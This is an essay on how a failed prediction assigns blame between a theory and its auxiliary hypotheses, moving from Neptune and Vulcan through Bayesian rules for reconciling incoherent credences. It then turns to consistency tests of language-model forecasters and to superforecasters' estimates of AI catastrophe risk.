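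At least one proposal to change Newton's law was testable. In the 1820s Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel suggested that gravity might vary from one body to another, but experiments had ruled this out by the 1840s (Lahav and Massimi 2014, *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence*). Le Verrier regarded any change to the law as a last resort. According to *Theoretical terms of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artifacts* (2017), changing the law was unattractive because earlier apparent difficulties with it had been resolved.

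Le Verrier therefore gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets, and used the irregularities in Uranus's orbit to calculate where the missing one should be. His French colleagues showed little interest, so he wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Galle found Neptune on 23 September 1846, the day the letter arrived, about one degree from the predicted place, as Astronomy's *March 11, 1811* (2026) recounts. John Couch Adams had also predicted the planet's position, but was off by about ten degrees.

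A planet placed at random along the zodiac would lie within a degree of a given point only about once in 180 times, so Galle's discovery was strong evidence for Le Verrier's explanation. It was also impressive evidence for Newton's theory, which was false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Strictly speaking, the theory and the auxiliary were both wrong, but blaming the auxiliary was correct because the error in Newton's theory is far too small at that distance to explain Uranus's irregular motion.

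### Vulcan

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, moves forward. Seen from the Earth, it moves about 5,600 arcseconds per century, where an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. In the breakdown that Berche and Medina reproduce, about 5,026 of these arcseconds come from the slow wobble of the Earth's axis and about 532 from the pull of the other planets. That leaves about 43 that Newton's theory does not explain.

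Le Verrier published a figure of 38 arcseconds per century for the unexplained advance of Mercury's perihelion in 1859, and the American astronomer Simon Newcomb corrected it to 43 in 1882. Le Verrier concluded that there must be unseen mass between Mercury and the Sun. *A special centennial* (Sheehan and Misch, 2016) describes why he doubted that this mass was a single planet. Such a planet would need roughly Mercury's mass and would be brighter than Mercury, so someone should have noticed it during a total eclipse or seen it cross the face of the Sun. He decided that a ring of small bodies was more likely.

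Then he heard from Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor with his own observatory, who wrote that he had seen a small black dot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier arrived at his door unannounced, questioned him for an hour and was convinced. Within a week he had calculated an orbit, and by February 1860 the new planet had a name, Vulcan. The dot was much too small to account for Mercury's motion, according to PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*. Le Verrier admitted this, but he believed in Vulcan for the rest of his life. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) recalculates the effect and finds that a Vulcan with 1/17 of Mercury's mass could not have produced it. The planet would have needed about 27 times that mass, or 1.6 times Mercury's, and might then have been visible since antiquity.

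Astronomers searched for Vulcan for almost fifty years. One calculation predicted that it would cross the Sun in the spring of 1860, but observers in Australia and India watched and saw nothing. At the eclipse of 1878, two experienced American observers, James Craig Watson and Lewis Swift, each reported two unknown objects near the Sun. The positions they reported did not match, and probably none of the objects was a planet. In 1908 an expedition from the Lick Observatory photographed 300 stars around the eclipsed Sun, all of them already known.

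Changing the law of gravitation did not work either. In Newton's law, the force falls with the square of the distance. In 1894 Asaph Hall showed that an exponent of 2.00000016 instead of 2 would account for Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds, but the new exponent gave wrong results for the Moon and other planets. Two years later Hugo von Seeliger proposed clouds of fine particles around the Sun, which convinced Newcomb that Newton's law could be kept. In November 1915 Einstein calculated the movement from his new general theory of relativity and got 43 arcseconds.

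### What an astronomer could have known in 1859

The Stanford Encyclopedia cites the two cases as a reason to expect little from Duhem's good sense, since the same strategy succeeded in one and failed in the other. Lahav and Massimi compare the cases with the present choice between dark energy and a new theory of gravity, and think cosmologists will be able to answer such questions only with hindsight.

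That is too pessimistic about Vulcan. A planet beyond Uranus would be faint and slow, so the lack of sightings was little evidence against it. A Mercury-sized planet close to the Sun would be bright and would sometimes pass in front of the Sun, so the lack of sightings counted heavily against it. Le Verrier made this argument himself and never answered it. He set it aside because of a single sighting by an amateur, of an object that would not have solved the problem even if it existed.

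It is much harder to see how anyone could have known that Newton's theory was at fault. Doubts about Vulcan did not count against a ring of small bodies or a cloud of dust, and no theory available in 1859 predicted Mercury's extra motion without also changing the predictions for the other planets. The discovery of Neptune had also made it more reasonable to look for hidden mass. Gershman (2019) notes that people often protect a belief by adding an *ad hoc* auxiliary hypothesis and that psychologists tend to count this as a flaw, but uses Neptune to illustrate that such hypotheses can also lead to discoveries.

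Astronomers confirmed Le Verrier's explanation of Uranus in one night of observation. Over half a century of eclipses, they ruled out one version after another of his explanation of Mercury without learning what should replace it.

Astronomers in 1859 knew that Newton's theory and their list of planets could not both be right. They also knew that Mercury's perihelion was moving too fast, and by how much, which let Le Verrier calculate the mass needed to explain the excess. The philosopher Michael Strevens thinks that Dorling's calculation mixes these two kinds of information.

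### Strevens's objection and the Newstein example

In *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), Strevens argues that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question. A sceptic about the Duhem-Quine problem holds that a failed prediction gives no guidance about where to put the blame. Dorling answers with posteriors that reflect every way the evidence bears on a theory. The sceptic can agree that evidence should change a theory's probability when it bears on the theory other than through the refutation, but denies that the refutation itself distributes blame. A posterior that mixes the two effects can't settle whether the refutation does this.

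In Strevens's imaginary Newstein example, the evidence refutes the conjunction of a theory and its auxiliary, and also bears on the theory by a separate route. The same happens if a theory and an auxiliary, each with a probability of 0.5, jointly imply that an instrument will read 5, and a laboratory then sends a single report with two results. The instrument read 7, and an unrelated experiment produced a result ten times as probable if the theory is true as if it is false.

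The failed prediction alone would have lowered both the theory and the auxiliary to 0.33. Someone who updates on the whole report, which includes an unrelated experiment, ends with the theory at 0.83 and the auxiliary at 0.08. The unrelated experiment accounts for the difference, though the final figures make it look as if the auxiliary deserved all the blame for the failure.

The laboratory report gives the two pieces of information in separate sentences. In most real cases, including the Moon and Mercury, both come from the same measurement, so a calculation has to separate them.

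### Deriving the rule

In the refuted pair of hypotheses, h is the one under assessment and a is the other. Strevens asks what probability, Q(h), someone should assign to h after learning only that h and a are not both true.

- Before the refutation, the probability that both are true is P(a | h) × P(h), so the probability that they are not both true is 1 − P(a | h)P(h).
- The hypothesis h can now be true only if a is false. The prior probability of that combination is P(h)(1 − P(a | h)).
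- Dividing the probability of the combination by the probability of what the person has learned gives the rule:

Q(h) = P(h)(1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h)P(h))

Exchanging h and a in the formula gives the new probability of the auxiliary. If h and a are independent beforehand, P(a | h) equals P(a). The table gives Q(h) for several pairs of independent priors.

| Prior of h | a at 0.3 | a at 0.6 | a at 0.9 |
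|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

Strevens counts two properties of the rule in its favour. First, better supported hypotheses lose less. When the auxiliary has a probability of 0.6, a hypothesis that starts at 0.9 keeps 87% of its probability, while one that starts at 0.3 keeps only 49%. Second, a hypothesis loses more when its auxiliary is well supported, as each row of the table shows from left to right. This fits ordinary practice, where a scientist who has checked the instruments carefully has less reason to blame them.

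The claim that better supported hypotheses lose less depends partly on the scale. In odds, the rule becomes:

new odds on h = old odds on h × (1 − P(a | h))

The multiplier does not depend on the hypothesis's own prior. With the auxiliary at 0.6, the odds on h fall by a factor of 2.5 whether h started at 0.9 or at 0.3. But when two independent hypotheses belong to the same refuted pair, the weaker one falls further on either scale, because the odds on each are multiplied by the probability that the other is false. Whichever hypothesis was more probable before a bare refutation is also more probable after it. "Blame whatever was least plausible" is a fairly good summary of Strevens, though a bad one of Dorling.

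### Why the two calculations differ

With Dorling's priors for the lunar case, 0.9 for Newton's theory and 0.6 for the auxiliary, Strevens's rule gives 0.36/0.46 = 0.78 for the theory and 0.06/0.46 = 0.13 for the auxiliary. Dorling's posteriors were 0.897 and 0.003. The difference comes from the probabilities assigned to the three combinations of theory and auxiliary that the refutation leaves possible.

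| | Prior | After the bare refutation | After all of Dorling's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory true, auxiliary false | 0.36 | 0.783 | 0.897 |
| Theory false, auxiliary true | 0.06 | 0.130 | 0.003 |
| Both false | 0.04 | 0.087 | 0.100 |

The bare refutation removes the combination in which both the theory and the auxiliary hypothesis are true and leaves the proportions among the others unchanged. Dorling then reduces the middle row by a factor of 50, because he estimates that 2% of rivals could produce the Moon's acceleration. If every rival could have produced it, his formulas would give the same numbers as Strevens's.

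For a scientist with these credences, learning only that something was wrong should have raised the probability that Newton's theory was false from 0.10 to 0.22. The particular size and direction of the discrepancy in the Moon's motion should then have lowered it almost to where it started. Dorling's conclusion that the discrepancy barely counted against Newton's theory depends entirely on this second update.

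Mercury shows that the recovery can mislead. Suppose, using invented figures, that an astronomer gives Newton's theory a probability of 0.95, and let the auxiliary be the claim that no unseen mass near the Sun is large enough to matter. If the auxiliary has a probability of 0.5 in 1859, the bare rule leaves the theory at 0.90. If the eclipse searches then justify raising the auxiliary's probability to 0.99, the bare rule lowers the theory to 0.16. But if the astronomer also believes, like Dorling's typical scientist, that only 2% of the rivals could explain the discrepancy, the theory stays at 0.86 and the auxiliary drops to 0.09. The astronomer is then confident that there is hidden mass near the Sun, which is roughly the position Seeliger and Newcomb took.

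They were wrong, and the bare rule would have brought them closer to the truth, though by ignoring good evidence. Known rivals did fail to explain Mercury, and Hall's attempt showed how hard it was to build one that succeeded. The mistake was to treat this as evidence about rivals nobody had thought of, one of which turned out to be general relativity.

### Fitelson and Waterman's criticism

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied to Strevens in *Bayesian Confirmation and Auxiliary Hypotheses Revisited* (2005). His solution assumes that the evidence affects the hypothesis only by refuting the pair. They argued that this idealization is much stronger than it appears, and that the solution oversimplifies the Duhem-Quine problem.

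The rule gives the correct final probability of h only if the evidence is exactly as probable when h is true and a is false as it is, on average, when h is false. For the rule to be correct about a as well, the same must hold with h and a exchanged. Both conditions can hold only if the evidence is equally probable under all three surviving combinations. Real measurements will rarely come close to this. In the lunar case, for example, Dorling's three probabilities are 1/20, 1/20 and 1/1,000.

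Strevens answered in the same year. His best defence is that the rule describes one component of the evidence's effect and need not give the final probability. Whatever the evidence is, the total change in the probability of h splits exactly into the change due to the bare refutation and the change due to everything else, as in the table above. The rule involves an idealization only when somebody treats the first component as the total change.

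In their rejoinder, *Comparative Bayesian Confirmation and the Quine–Duhem Problem* (2007), Fitelson and Waterman called this reply largely useful but held that it did not properly address their most important worries. They issued a revised challenge that focused on comparative confirmation. People who face a failed prediction want to know whether the evidence counts more against the theory or against the auxiliary.

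The bare rule can get that comparison backwards. Suppose the theory starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9. A bare refutation cuts the odds on the theory by a factor of 10 and the odds on the auxiliary by only 2.5, so the theory takes most of the blame. On Dorling's full calculation, with 2% of rivals able to explain the evidence, the odds on the theory hardly change and the odds on the auxiliary collapse. The blame shifts to the auxiliary once fewer than about half of the rivals can explain the evidence. This can happen in ordinary cases, since most interesting anomalies are hard for rivals to explain too.

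Both sides accept the derivation. They disagree about whether an account of one component counts as a solution to the Duhem-Quine problem, and about how often the other component is small enough to neglect. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, a later comparison of the two Bayesian models, prefers Dorling's. This is probably the right choice for a scientist who has a measurement, because there is no good reason to discard relevant evidence to isolate the effect of the refutation. Strevens has the stronger argument against the sceptic, since his rule shows that a refutation distributes blame even when nothing else is known, provided that the hypotheses have priors.

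### A bare refutation in a set of credences

None of these philosophers was writing about incoherent forecasts, so applying Strevens's rule to such forecasts is an inference, though it looks like a reasonable one. A person who finds that three of their credences conflict has learned that their evidence cannot support all three, which is almost exactly the situation the rule describes.

The match is imperfect because the size and direction of the conflict are also evidence. The bare rule is the closer model until researchers know enough about people's mistakes to use that evidence. But its assumption of equal probabilities is only a default, and could be as badly wrong here as it was for the Moon.

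To use the rule, let h be the claim that a particular credence is the one the person's evidence supports, and let a be the claim that the same is true of every other credence in the set. P(h) is the second-order plausibility of that credence. P(a | h) also matters, because credences that come from the same line of thought may be well or badly founded together. The rule gives a new probability that the credence is sound. Applying it to each credence shows which one deserves the most suspicion, but not what number should replace it.

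Strevens's rule cannot supply the plausibilities it starts from. If a person considers three credences equally plausible and equally connected to one another, the rule assigns them equal blame, and the person still does not know which to change.

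## The energy-crisis forecast and the reconciliation of incoherent probabilities

Bayes's theorem requires coherent priors, so a person with incoherent credences can't simply apply it. The person in the earlier example puts powerful AI at 0.8, catastrophe given powerful AI at 0.2 and catastrophe at 0.05. Suppose they learn something three times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The theorem gives a posterior of about 0.14 if they start from 0.05, and about 0.36 if they start from the 0.16 that the other two credences imply. Both calculations are correct, and the theorem provides no basis for choosing between the two priors.

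Lindley and colleagues proposed a way round this in their 1978 report, with a journal version in 1979. They treat a stated probability as a reading from an imperfect instrument, the human mind. A surveyor's measured angles and distances rarely fit the laws of geometry exactly, so the surveyor uses those laws to infer a consistent set. In the same way, an investigator with coherent probabilities of their own can treat somebody's incoherent probabilities as data and use Bayes's theorem to infer the coherent ones behind them. Replacing the incoherent probabilities with the inferred ones is called reconciliation. The investigator may be a second person, or the forecaster thinking more carefully.

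### The investigator's three distributions

Write A for an event, s for the probability that the forecaster states, and c for the coherent probability that the statement imperfectly expresses. The investigator needs three things:

- P(A), the investigator's own probability for the event.
- P(c | A) and P(c | not-A), which describe the forecaster's skill. A good forecaster's c is usually high for events that happen and low for events that don't.
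- P(s | c), which describes the forecaster's slips in turning an opinion into a number.

Lindley and colleagues assume that s depends on the outside world only through c, so the slips themselves carry no news about the event.

In the internal approach, the investigator uses the forecaster's stated probabilities, s, to estimate the coherent probabilities, c, that the forecaster really holds, by computing P(c | s), which is proportional to P(s | c) × P(c). In the external approach, the investigator estimates whether the event, A, will happen by computing P(A | s). The two approaches can give quite different answers. In one of the report's examples, a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.3. The internal approach puts the forecaster's coherent probability for the event at 0.65. But an investigator who started at 0.5 and thinks this forecaster fairly skilled ends at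 0.77, because such a forecaster is more likely to make those two statements when the event is going to happen. In the extreme case, an investigator who knows that a meteorologist always says 0.6 before wet days and 0.4 before dry ones can be certain of rain on hearing 0.6.

Someone trying to repair their own credences needs the internal approach. It gives a finer version of second-order plausibility, since P(c | s) covers every size of error and not just whether a credence is right or wrong. It assumes that the person has a coherent opinion to recover, but someone who has never considered how their 0.8 and 0.2 bear on their 0.05 may not have one yet. Even a perfectly recovered opinion may not be the one the person's evidence supports.

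### Four numbers about an energy crisis

The main example is a forecast of whether the United States would have a major energy crisis in the following decade. The forecaster states four probabilities:

- 0.7 for a crisis, judged directly.
- 0.5 for a crisis if somebody develops effective new ways of using solar energy.
- 0.8 for a crisis if nobody does.
- 0.5 for the new solar methods.

The last three imply a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65 for a crisis, which conflicts with the 0.7.

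To avoid specifying all three distributions, Lindley and colleagues assume that the errors follow a bell curve centred on the coherent value and that the investigator has no strong prior view about what the forecaster thinks. The method of least squares then gives roughly the best coherent set. It minimizes the sum of the squared changes, with each square divided by the variance of that number's error (the square of the error's typical size).

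Suppose all four errors are independent and have a variance of one unit. The direct estimate then has a variance of 1. The variance of the implied estimate is approximately

0.5² + 0.5² + (0.5 − 0.8)² = 0.59

The first two terms come from errors in the conditional probabilities, and the third from an error in the probability of new solar methods. The reconciled total is an average of the two estimates in which the less noisy one counts for more:

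0.7 + (0.65 − 0.7) / (1 + 0.59) ≈ 0.67

The other numbers change as well:

| | Stated | Reconciled |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Crisis, given new solar methods | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Crisis, without them | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| New solar methods | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Every number changes because, with squared penalties, several small changes carry a smaller total penalty than one large change. Cutting the total alone to 0.65 would give a penalty of 0.05², or 0.0025, while the four changes in the table give a combined penalty of about 0.0016. Each number changes in proportion to the variance of its error multiplied by its influence on the conflict. The solar probability changes least because changing it by 0.1 changes the implied total by only 0.03. The size of its change doesn't indicate how well founded it is.

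The result therefore depends mostly on the assumed errors. If the investigator thought the direct estimate had four times the variance of the others, the total would move to 0.656, and the rest would hardly change. If one of the numbers were known exactly, like the probability that a team wins the toss, it would not move at all. L. J. Savage had complained that people give up their "unsure" opinions to keep their "sure" ones, although no theory said what these words meant. The error sizes give the words a meaning, but someone still has to supply those sizes.

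Reconciliation also makes the total more precise, where precision is one divided by the variance. In this example, the reconciled total is 2.7 times as precise as the original 0.7. The gain comes from having two independent estimates of the same quantity, and it shrinks quickly if they are not independent.

### Applying the method to the AI credences

Lindley and colleagues give a separate formula for cases where one event is a necessary condition for another. Their example is that nobody can die of cancer without first developing it. If someone puts the probability of developing cancer at 0.4 and of dying of it if they develop it at 0.7, their probability of dying of cancer should be 0.28. If they have put it at 0.35 instead, the formula reconciles the two figures to 0.31.

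Powerful AI is a necessary condition for catastrophe as the earlier example defines it, so the same formula applies:

0.05 + (0.16 − 0.05) / (1 + 0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.05 + 0.11/1.68 ≈ 0.115

This is an approximation. The exact minimization of the squared changes gives credences of 0.79 in powerful AI, 0.147 in catastrophe given powerful AI, and 0.117 in catastrophe. The credence in catastrophe more than doubles, the conditional credence falls by about a quarter, and the credence in powerful AI hardly changes.

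The assumption of equal errors is hard to believe here, because it implies that somebody who says 0.05 is as likely to be off by 0.07 as somebody who says 0.8. Lindley and colleagues warn that plain probabilities may be a poor scale when the numbers are small, and suggest using the logarithm of the odds (log-odds) instead. On that scale, a move from 0.05 to 0.12 is nearly twice as large as a move from 0.8 to 0.87.

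There are other reasonable measures. Nau (1981), in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability*, objected that the investigator's distributions are hard to assess and the calculations complex, and explored linear programming as a simpler method. One measure that Nau considers is the largest change to any single number, which the investigator then makes as small as possible. Applying these rules to the three credences gives:

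| | Powerful AI | Catastrophe, given powerful AI | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Least squares, equal errors in probability | 0.79 | 0.147 | 0.117 |
| Least squares, equal errors in log-odds | 0.77 | 0.118 | 0.091 |
| Smallest possible largest change | 0.74 | 0.143 | 0.107 |

The choice of scale made no visible difference in the energy example because any average of 0.65 and 0.7 is close to 0.67. Lindley and colleagues took this as a sign that the procedure is fairly robust, but the choice matters much more for the AI totals, which differ by a factor of 3.2. Their shortcut for log-odds, which sets the error sizes from the stated numbers, would leave the AI total at about 0.063, little more than half of what equal errors give.

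If all the errors are equal and independent, the method also gives more weight to step-by-step estimates than to direct ones. The implied total of 0.16 has only 0.68 times the variance of the direct estimate, because multiplying an error by a probability shrinks it. This justifies trusting the computed total more only if the errors in the steps are no larger than the error in the direct estimate.

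If the person knows that they gave the 0.05 without thinking, the investigator can assign it a larger error. With a typical error of 0.1 for the total and 0.02 for each of the other two probabilities, the total rises to about 0.157 and the other two barely change. The method can therefore attribute nearly all of the incoherence to one estimate, but only if someone supplies the information that this estimate is less reliable.

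### Who reconciles the investigator?

An obvious objection is that the method assumes the coherence it is supposed to produce. If people are so prone to incoherence, it is strange to assume that one of them has coherent opinions about everybody's mistakes. And if the forecaster has access to such an investigator, it is unclear why the forecaster's numbers were incoherent to begin with. Lindley and colleagues concede that incoherent core distributions would themselves need reconciling, and that this regress stops only if somebody assumes coherence at some point. They think this assumption is reasonable because a person who makes mistakes in quick judgements may still be able to find and correct them with pencil and paper. They add that the investigator's distributions, once settled, can be used for many problems.

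The reply is better than it may look, at least for the least-squares version, because the investigator needs only three error sizes. If the errors are independent, any three positive numbers are consistent with each other, so it is much easier to be coherent about them than about the credences. But the investigator's estimates can still conflict if they estimate the same error in two ways. A person might say that their credence of 0.2 could be off by 0.05, then give a credence of 0.35 when a friend asks the question differently.

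Brown and Lindley (1978), two of the three collaborators, are less satisfied with the Bayesian approach in a companion report, *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*. They call it awkward to implement and say that it runs into higher-order incoherence. They suggest instead measuring how stable each judgement is, meaning how far it would probably shift if the person thought about it longer, and changing the stable ones least. They admit that they have not fully developed the rationale, and this approach also needs consistent higher-order judgements.

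Brown and Lindley also explain why it is uncomfortable to have no method for reconciling conflicting estimates. A US defence official had to estimate how many Soviet soldiers were in Eastern Europe in November 1977. The official could scale up the figure from a thorough study made in March 1976, divide a reliable count for one part of Poland by that part's share of the total, or use one of several other methods. The answers differed enough to imply different defence decisions. Brown and Lindley report that some decision analysts deal with such conflicts by giving precedence to the more complex calculation, or avoid them by asking for only the numbers that one calculation needs. The second approach guarantees coherence because it produces no other estimate that could conflict with the first.

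Finding the error sizes is a more serious problem than the regress. Lindley and colleagues asked one subject for the probabilities of five possible causes of the subject's own death, and for a range around each. The five summed to 0.83. Making them sum to 1 raises each by 0.034 if the errors are equal, but by amounts from 0.01 to 0.06 if the errors are equal in log-odds. Lindley and colleagues used the width of each range as a guide to the size of its error, which is practical, but people may be as bad at judging their own uncertainty as at judging anything else. They say that nobody had yet shown that laypeople or experts could supply this information for problems of any difficulty, but defend the model as a way to see what information reconciliation requires.

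Correlated errors are even harder to judge. A forecaster often considers the same factors when estimating a total and a conditional probability, so a mistake about one factor distorts both. If the errors in the energy example have correlations of 0.5, reconciliation increases precision by only half. It would triple precision if the errors were independent and the solar probability were known. The reconciled total is still 0.67. Lindley and colleagues recommend asking people only for upper and lower limits on the correlations, because the correlations affect the precision of the reconciled probabilities much more than their values.

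This is again true when the estimates are close together, but not for the AI credences. If the errors in the total and the conditional credence have a correlation of 0.8, the reconciled total rises from 0.115 to about 0.149. None of these calculations allows for a shared bias. Lindley and colleagues mention bias as a possible extension, but their examples assume that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low.

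### Does making credences coherent make them more accurate?

For rules that involve only addition, part of the answer is a theorem. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower scores are better. If somebody gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.3, the nearest coherent pair is 0.65 and 0.35. This pair scores better either way: its squared errors sum to 0.245 rather than 0.25 if the event occurs, and to 0.845 rather than 0.85 if it doesn't.

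The multiplication rule is not of this kind, but the least-squares repair of the AI credences happens to have the same property. The table gives the sum of squared errors, excluding the credence conditional on powerful AI not arriving.

| | As stated | Reconciled by least squares |
|---|---|---|
| No powerful AI by 2050 | 0.643 | 0.638 |
| Powerful AI, no catastrophe | 0.083 | 0.079 |
| Powerful AI and catastrophe | 1.583 | 1.551 |

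Unlike the reconciled set, each of the three repairs that change a single credence scores worse than the original set in at least one outcome. This is an argument for spreading the change across several credences. But the improvement is small, and it applies only to the summed score. If no catastrophe occurs, the reconciled 0.117 is a worse forecast of catastrophe than the original 0.05.

Several studies from 1987 to 1994 found no consistent relationship between how coherent people's probability judgments are and how accurate they are. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that these studies were too small and that their measures did not match, since opposite errors cancelled out in the coherence score but not in the accuracy score. Zhu, Newall and colleagues found a positive relationship. They explain it, and the earlier failures to find it, with a model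 in which people judge probabilities from a limited number of mental samples, and drawing more samples makes them both more coherent and more accurate.

The most detailed evidence comes from experiments using questions with known answers. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, adjusted each person's judgements to make them coherent, and gave more weight in the group average to people whose original judgements were more coherent. This improved on a simple average by up to 30%. Collins and colleagues later reanalysed the data, which came from 58 psychology students. For each of 60 topics, the students judged four related statements, such as that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the Moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was.

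Collins and colleagues first made everybody's answers coherent, so that any further gain would come from the weighting alone. In simulated groups of up to 100 people drawn from the sample, weighting by coherence reduced the average error by up to 21.4% compared with equal weights. In a second set of experiments, 2,858 people worked out probabilities about two imaginary species of turtle from statistics that they could combine with Bayes's theorem, and the reduction was up to 38.0%. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, applied similar weights to nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election, from about 16,000 people, and also improved accuracy.

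The two experiments probably worked for different reasons. Solving the turtle problems requires the laws of probability, but in the quiz, a person who knows that Armstrong was first will give coherent answers without thinking about probability. The weighting worked better when the researchers spread the related statements apart than when they presented them together, because people who see the statements together can make their answers consistent without knowing anything about the Moon. A forecaster who checks an AI estimate for consistency before publishing it likewise removes much of the evidence of what the forecaster knows.

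Participants' coherence on the other quiz topics poorly predicted their accuracy on the topic at hand, so it did not identify people who were reliable in general. Coherence can also mislead, because coherent answers can be inaccurate. Four participants in the turtle experiments answered 0.5 to everything, which was perfectly coherent but wrong by about 0.25 on average. Someone certain that Aldrin was first on the moon would also be coherent, despite being wrong.

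### Consistency checks on language models

Language models allow much larger tests because researchers can ask a model thousands of related questions without giving it access to its earlier answers. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested that year's models against ten consistency rules. It used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 generated from news articles, and compared each model's Brier score with how badly the model broke each rule.

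Violations of the multiplication rule, which the AI credences break, were among the best predictors of accuracy. Across two sets of questions and two measures of incoherence, their correlations with the Brier score ranged from 0.69 to 0.92. Violations of the rule in the energy-crisis example, that a total must equal the average over two conditions, were much less reliable predictors, with correlations from −0.11 to 0.77. For negation, the correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.67. Paleka and colleagues note that some of this association arises because better models are both more coherent and more accurate. The number of models was also small.

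The researchers also tried to improve GPT-4o-mini by forcing it to be consistent. A program asked it related questions and replaced its answers with the consistent set a bettor would use to exploit the original ones. Repeating this up to four times made the model more consistent on the rules the program used, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other rules. This does not contradict the theorem about squared errors, which applies to the whole set of related answers, not to the one question somebody wants answered.

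Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured incoherence as the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading at a model's probabilities. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 related events concerning a stock's next-day return, for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. The guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents to 20 cents across models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings on the two measures still agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91.

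The measure can also narrow down where a conflict lies. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of returns and 0.8167 to the two combined, and the winning bets involved only these three of the 14 answers. But as with the Dutch book against the AI credences, the profit does not show which of the three is badly founded.

The newest of these studies comes closest to using the information that reconciliation lacks. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) started with forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the news. They had another model write related questions whose probabilities had to be consistent with one another, then trained a smaller model to revise the forecasts, given GPT-5.1's reasoning for each. The test set contained 1,587 questions from May to July 2026, all later than the training data.

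| Method | Change in Brier score | 
|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent set | −2.79% |
| Trained model, without the reasoning | −2.67% |
| Average of ten runs on the same question | −6.57% |
| Trained model, with the reasoning | −9.32% |
| Untrained model told to reconcile | +3.98% |

The untrained model removed every inconsistency but made the forecasts worse, whereas the trained model improved them considerably while leaving some inconsistencies in place. Without access to the reasoning, the trained model lost most of its advantage. This fits the view that the probabilities alone are not enough to determine how much each one is in error, and that facts about how the forecaster reached them can help. The result does not prove that view, because a model that reads several pieces of research on related questions may improve a forecast even where nothing conflicts. The method also depends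 on training with questions whose answers are known, and no such collection exists for AI catastrophe.

None of these studies identifies which number in an incoherent set is wrong. Weighting by coherence identifies which people to trust, and Yuan and colleagues' model produces revised forecasts without showing which of the original ones were wrong. Existing data from the turtle experiments could be used to investigate this, because every probability in them has a known correct value. Researchers could count how often the largest error in an incoherent set was in a conditional probability and how often it was in a total.

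## Superforecasters' missed forecast on AI and their estimates of AI risk

Some forecasts about AI can fail as the predictions about Uranus and Mercury did, because their outcomes are known within a few years. In 2022, superforecasters, people selected for their excellent record on short-run questions, gave a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The superforecasters had also given low probabilities to an AI-caused catastrophe, and it is not obvious whether their mistake about mathematics counts against those estimates.

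### The tournament

The forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The institute then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated the questions again and submitted new individual forecasts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, so it rewarded good written arguments as well as accuracy.

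Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the forecasters, so for questions about years after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what the other superforecasters and experts will say. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the people who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk. That would support the low estimates if skill at predicting other forecasters carried over to predicting the distant future, but there is little evidence that it does. The superforecasters' advantage also came from predicting each other, and they are a fairly small community that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

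The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as one in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster put the probability of this by 2100 at 2.13%, and the median AI expert put it at 12%. The median estimates for AI causing extinction, which the tournament defined as reducing the population below 5,000, were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

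### What the miss could count against

The Olympiad result was the largest of several surprises. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the results AI achieved. Among the benchmarks, MATH contains competition math problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts.

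| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

A forecast of 2.3% does not rule the event out, so the medal did not refute the superforecasters as strictly as Mercury refuted Newton's theory and its auxiliaries. This adds luck to the list of possible explanations:

- They expected AI to progress too slowly.
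- They misjudged the link between progress and danger.
- Their skill does not extend to AI, or to questions about the more distant future.
- They were unlucky.

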